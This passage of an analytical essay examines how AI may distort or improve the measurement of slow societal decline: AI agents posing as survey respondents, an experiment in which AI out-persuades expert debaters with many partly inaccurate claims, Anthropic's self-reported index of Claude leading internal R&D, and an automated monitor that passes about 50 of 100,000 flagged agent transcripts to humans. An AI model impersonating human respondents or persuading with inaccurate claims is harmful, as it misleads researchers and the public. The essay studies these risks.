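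Prolific funded a study with more reassuring results. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On Mechanical Turk the figure was 16%. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and won't let outsiders examine its detection tool. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent that can complete one survey might still fail to keep up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members for months. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific gives the argument some independent support.

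People can also ask a chatbot for help and submit the answers themselves. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste something on a page with an open question, though many may have had innocent reasons. Stanford's business school gives the example of employees letting AI fill in a workplace survey about diversity. The answers may be so pleasant that managers conclude nobody faces discrimination. Asking people not to use AI can reduce the problem.

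A constant share of AI answers would do little to hide a slow decline. If 6% of responses came from AI agents that gave the same answers every year, a real fall of 10 points among people would appear as 9.4. A growing share could hide much more. Suppose the proportion of people who say a human explained a decision to them drops by 1 point a year, from 60% to 50% over ten years, while agents that always say yes grow steadily from none of the respondents to 20%. The survey would report 60% at the end (0.8 × 50 + 20) and stay within about half a point of that throughout.

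Cost currently limits this kind of contamination. Zhang and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. None of the tests caught it, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, doubt that this protection will last, because AI is quickly getting cheaper. They suggest using cameras or eye-tracking to check that respondents are human, but warn that undocumented workers and political minorities may refuse. A survey free of AI could then miss some of the people the government treats worst.

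### Out-arguing the experts

Even if the figures are accurate, people have to agree on what they mean. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how well AI can change people's minds. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, asked people in Britain how much they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, then had them discuss it by text with an AI system or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. People who talked to a debater moved about 8 points further towards the persuader's side than people who chatted about something non-political, and those who talked to AI moved about 13 points further.

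AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. In a separate experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave about 21p more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more.

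The effect on opinions mostly wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically insignificant 0.4. Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences outside an experiment may depend on how often people talk to AI. The participants had agreed to take part and typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, and few voters would give a campaign that much time.

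So the study doesn't show that AI makes the public worse at judging. An AI system arguing that a town council has lost control of its decisions might be as persuasive as one denying it, and could help residents notice. But participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, which should worry anyone who counts on public debate. How strongly they felt that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. If a few companies supply most of the persuasion, they could tilt a debate by choosing which positions their systems will argue for. No experiment has yet tested whether people who discuss a slow decline with a chatbot end up better or worse informed about it.

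News organisations might correct some false claims, but they too were in decline before chatbots. More than a third of American newspapers have closed since 2005, so fewer reporters attend council meetings. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts that AI systems that choose which information gets attention will draw governments towards visible crises and away from slow problems. The prediction rests on a simulation that uses no real-world data, and newspapers favoured sudden events long before AI.

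### Laboratories that measure themselves

The public has to rely on AI companies for some of the most important figures about AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It is the fourth level on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). Anthropic said none of the work it had measured was at level 5.

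According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from its Slack messages and other internal records. Outsiders can't read these, so they can't check whether a task that Anthropic put at level 4 belongs at level 3. It is also unclear whether the company might be tempted to report too high or too low a figure, because a high one may impress investors but alarm regulators. Anthropic could also stop publishing the index at any time.

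It is still much better to have the index than not. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This seems right. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes government tests of AI systems on simplified research tasks, but a score on these tests doesn't show how much of a company's work the system does.

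Outside reviewers can help if companies give them access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review cites METR's own work showing that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to the kind of survey Anthropic had used as evidence. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to its staff's.

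About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Raj says that an automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week, and that about 50 reach a human. People therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and depend on software to choose the right ones.

### Someone to read the backlog

AI could also remove the delays that hid earlier declines. Jonathan Shanklin had to work through years of ozone readings on paper, and for sixteen years nobody added up the causes of death among middle-aged white Americans. Every month, an AI system could search each official series for a break in the trend, by age, region and cause, and compare the latest figure with one from 1990 as easily as with last year's.

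It would also find breaks that aren't there, about 500 in 10,000 stable series at the usual threshold of two standard errors. Raising the threshold to four would leave fewer than one false alarm, but the yearly survey described earlier would then need about 27 readings instead of 17 to show a decline of 1 point a year. A better approach is to keep the low threshold and have someone check each alarm against other evidence. AI might also make those checks cheaper.

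It is uncertain how well AI can do such checking. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of assessing whether social-science results could be reproduced. People working with AI did better than teams that AI led, but no better than people alone. Newer systems may do better. Anthropic reports that in 2024 AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark that required them to rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results, and that they reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later.

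AI has also created new records. Anthropic (2026) studied how people used Claude in November 2025 by having Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how much independence users gave it. No statistics office could have read so many conversations by hand. But the company again chose what to count. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people who had agreed to share them. Anthropic's filter for work-related use would remove 48% of this material. It would remove personal and sensitive conversations at the highest rates, and those are the ones that would contain any evidence of people handing over decisions about their marriages.

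Some researchers would go further and use AI in place of missing respondents. QUT, an Australian university, reports on a study in which AI models predicted the results of many social-science experiments surprisingly well, but warns that simulated respondents are no direct substitute for real people. They would be especially poor at detecting slow change, because a model trained on what people wrote in 2024 may still give the same answers in 2034, and the survey would then show no change.

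### Instruments that can fail separately

If three instruments each have a 20% chance of missing a decline, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is less than 1%. If all three use the same AI model to sort their data, a single fault in the model could make them all miss it, and the chance of that could be close to 20%. The ozone scientists and the cod scientists each had a second instrument that gave a false reading. They corrected the mistake because they could eventually check that reading against something else.

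| Instrument | How AI could distort it | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Open online polls | Agents answer in place of people | Some people take surveys for a living |
| Face-to-face surveys | Chatbots influence opinions before the interview | Many households refuse |
| Payroll records and death certificates | AI systems fill in or classify the forms | The forms do not ask who makes decisions |
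| Laboratories' indices | The laboratory's own AI may sort the records | The laboratory decides what to publish |
| Conversations that users donate | Researchers may use AI to sort them | Volunteers may be unusual |

Face-to-face surveys are the best protected against fake respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* says that concerns about AI become "virtually nonexistent" when interviewers meet people in person, as they do for the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. Both draw a fresh sample each time, so they also avoid professional survey-takers. But these interviews are expensive, and people can still refuse to take part.

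Payroll and death records don't rely on anyone's opinion, but one set of records can be based partly on another. ADP, the payroll company whose records show the fall in young workers' jobs, adjusts its monthly estimate of national employment to match official job counts. Its estimate could fill in for a missing month of official data, but an error that lasted for years in the official counts would eventually affect both. The Census Bureau's survey of AI use at firms has the advantage of not being run by an AI company, but it depends on the same government that dismissed McEntarfer.

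### Is AI making us see better or worse?

To find out whether AI is spoiling online surveys, a statistics office could put the same questions to 2,000 people online and 2,000 people face to face every year. Their answers will differ from the start, since people tend to be more polite to an interviewer, so the office would look for growth in the difference. If it widened by 1 percentage point a year, the trend would reach two standard errors after about five surveys. The office could then check the identities of some online respondents to see whether AI agents were responsible.

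The office could measure the benefits of AI by giving it to only half of the analysts in the test described earlier, in which they look for artificial declines. Some of the declines should be embarrassing to the company that supplies the AI system. If the analysts who use the system find more declines overall but miss the embarrassing ones, the office can't trust it on the subject of AI.

Anthropic's outside evaluators could check its index by drawing 400 tasks at random and rating them themselves. If they agreed with the company, they should put 26% of the tasks at level 4, give or take 4 points. A result of 15% or 40% would mean that the company and its evaluators disagree about what counts as Claude leading.

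AI may well strengthen some of these sources and weaken others. It could make death certificates and payroll records far more useful while ruining cheap opinion polls. That would make it easier to track mortality and jobs but more expensive to track autonomy, because researchers would still have to ask people whether they make their own decisions, and would have to pay interviewers to visit them.
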